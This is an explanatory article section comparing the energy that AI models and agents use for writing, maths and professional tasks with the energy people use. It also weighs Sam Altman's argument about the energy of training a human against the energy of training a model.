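The model GLM 5.2 used 0.430 MJ (119 Wh) per task and saved 1.64 expert hours on average, or 73 Wh per expert hour saved. The table shows other results from the study, converted in the same way.

| AI system | Expert hours saved per MJ | Energy per expert hour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B on one B200 chip | 11.7 | 24 Wh |
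| Gemma 4 31B on eight H100s | 10.9 | 26 Wh |
| GPT-OSS 120B on eight H100s | 6.4 | 44 Wh |
| GLM 5.2 on eight H200s | 3.8 | 73 Wh |
| Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100s | 2.4 | 114 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, compared with experts who used AI | 1.3 | 207 Wh |

In an hour, the expert's brain uses 20 Wh, less than any of these systems. The expert's whole body uses 100 Wh, more than each of four of the systems, and a laptop adds about 30 Wh. Cooling would add about 13% to the systems' figures, at the typical overhead in Bahi's database. AI agents and people therefore use broadly similar amounts of energy for professional work, and which uses less depends on whether the person's figure covers the brain or the whole body. If it covers only the brain's extra 1 W, the person uses far less.

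### Whether the work is equally good

None of the per-word figures accounts for quality. Olin-Ammentorp compares ordinary speech with a model's text regardless of content. Zeinali and colleagues do test quality, and with their weights for each occupation, GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert on about 58% of tasks. Human experts agreed with the AI judge on 23 of the 32 comparisons they reviewed, so the judging is imperfect.

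The estimate of hours saved also excludes the time needed to check the agent's work. If an expert spent half an hour checking each output, GLM 5.2 would save only 1.14 hours per task, and the energy per hour saved would rise from 73 to about 105 Wh. Making four attempts at each task instead of one used four times as much energy but raised the value of the successful work by only about a quarter, from $74 to $93 per task.

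Competition mathematics gives a cleaner test because each answer is right or wrong. Yang and Armour measured 1.5 to 50 Wh of chip energy per correct answer among the models that solved more than 80% of problems from the AIME, a contest for strong high-school students. The contest allows three hours for 15 problems, so a 20 W brain uses 4 Wh per problem. A student who solves half of them uses 8 Wh per correct answer. The most efficient models use less than that even with cooling included, and the least efficient use several times as much.

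### Earlier studies of writing and illustration

Tomlinson and colleagues had reported a far larger advantage for AI in 2024. They compared carbon emissions instead of energy, and found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. For each hour a writer or illustrator worked, they counted an hour's share of an average resident's entire carbon footprint. In the United States, that footprint is about 15 tonnes a year, which comes to 1.7 kg per hour, or 1.4 kg for the time it takes to write a 250-word page.

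Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to energy, water and cost in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They concluded that, for the same output, a US worker's impact was 40 to 150 times that of Llama 3 70B and 1,200 to 4,400 times that of a much smaller model.

A writer who hands a page to a chatbot still heats a house and drives a car, and may use the free hour for something that emits more. The studies therefore show how much a person emits while writing, not how much using AI would reduce emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't counted such rebound effects or the loss of people's jobs, and that AI can't replace people in every task.

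The laptop's energy is easier to justify as a saving. A 30 W laptop uses 25 Wh while someone spends 50 minutes writing a page, about 70 times the energy of a short chat answer. This saving disappears if the writer spends the 50 minutes correcting the chatbot's draft instead.

The 2024 studies and the newer measurements differ mostly in what they count for the person. A US resident's carbon footprint over the time taken by the median expert task in *Joules-to-GDP* is 4 kg of carbon dioxide. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity emits 400 g, GLM 5.2 emits about 80 g per successful task, including the energy used in failed attempts. By the older method, AI would therefore still emit about 50 times less than the person, although it uses more energy than the expert's brain.

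### Raising a person and training a model

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Critics often compare the energy of training a model with what a person uses to answer one question, and *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports that Altman called this unfair. According to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he counted 20 years of life and food towards the energy of training a human, and then the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Altman said the fair comparison is the energy per answer once the model is trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

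*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the comparison. The claim about answers is fairly well supported for short written answers. A person's brain uses 8 to 17 Wh while they write 125 to 250 words at 300 words per hour, compared with 0.34 Wh for the chatbot. The claim is doubtful for long professional tasks, where AI agents use more energy than the expert's brain.

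The human counterpart to training a model can be taken as the energy a person uses by the age of 20. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so a 20 W brain uses 3.5 MWh and a 100 W body uses 17.5 MWh. The figure for the body is somewhat too high because a small child's body uses less than 100 W. In Garland and Heneghan's model, a university with 20,000 students uses 17.3 MWh on AI each year, not counting training, which is about the same as the body's 20-year total.

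Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used in 25 years of human life, 22 MWh at 100 W, with that used to train a model of 10 billion parameters. Training larger models takes far more energy than raising a person. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, or 21.6 GWh at the chips' rated 700 W. That would sustain about 1,200 people at 100 W for 20 years, or 6,200 brains at 20 W. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 the same year, about 2 GWh, which would sustain about 110 people for 20 years. Neither total includes cooling.

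But a company can run many copies of one trained model, while each person has to learn separately. Suppose a model that took 21.6 GWh to train answers a billion messages a day for a year, the daily volume that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in late 2024. Training then adds 0.06 Wh to each answer, or 17% of the 0.34 Wh needed to produce it. With a thousandth of the traffic, training adds 59 Wh, far more than producing the answer takes. A person's 17.5 MWh, spread over 80,000 working hours, adds about 220 Wh to each hour, more than twice what the body uses in that hour. Sharing the training among many users therefore supports Altman's case more than the length of a childhood does.

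Counting failed training runs would raise the machine's share. DeepSeek's total leaves out its earlier research and experiments. If that work used as much energy as the final run, the 0.06 Wh in the example would double to 0.12 Wh, which is still small for a popular model.

Schooling adds to the human total, but teachers' own energy use contributes little. A teacher whose body uses 100 W for 1,000 hours a year uses 1.3 MWh over 13 years, or 52 kWh for each of 25 pupils. School buildings and buses probably use much more. Including them would be reasonable if the machine's total also included the energy used to build the data center and the energy the engineers use over their working lives.

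Including the energy used during human evolution is harder to justify. If each of Altman's 100 billion people used 17.5 MWh, and the total were divided equally among the 8 billion now alive, each person's share would be about 220 MWh. But language models learned from text that people wrote, so they depend on the same evolution. This energy should therefore be counted for both sides or neither, and counting it for both leaves the difference between them about the same.

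Most of an upbringing isn't training for work. Children eat to live and grow, and their parents would feed them whatever work they later did. Using a chatbot for a task doesn't change how many children people raise, so neither the energy used in an upbringing nor the energy of a finished training run is relevant to whether a person or a chatbot should do the task. Training energy matters when a company decides whether to train another model. The alternative is to keep using an existing model, so a comparison with raising 1,200 people doesn't help the company decide.
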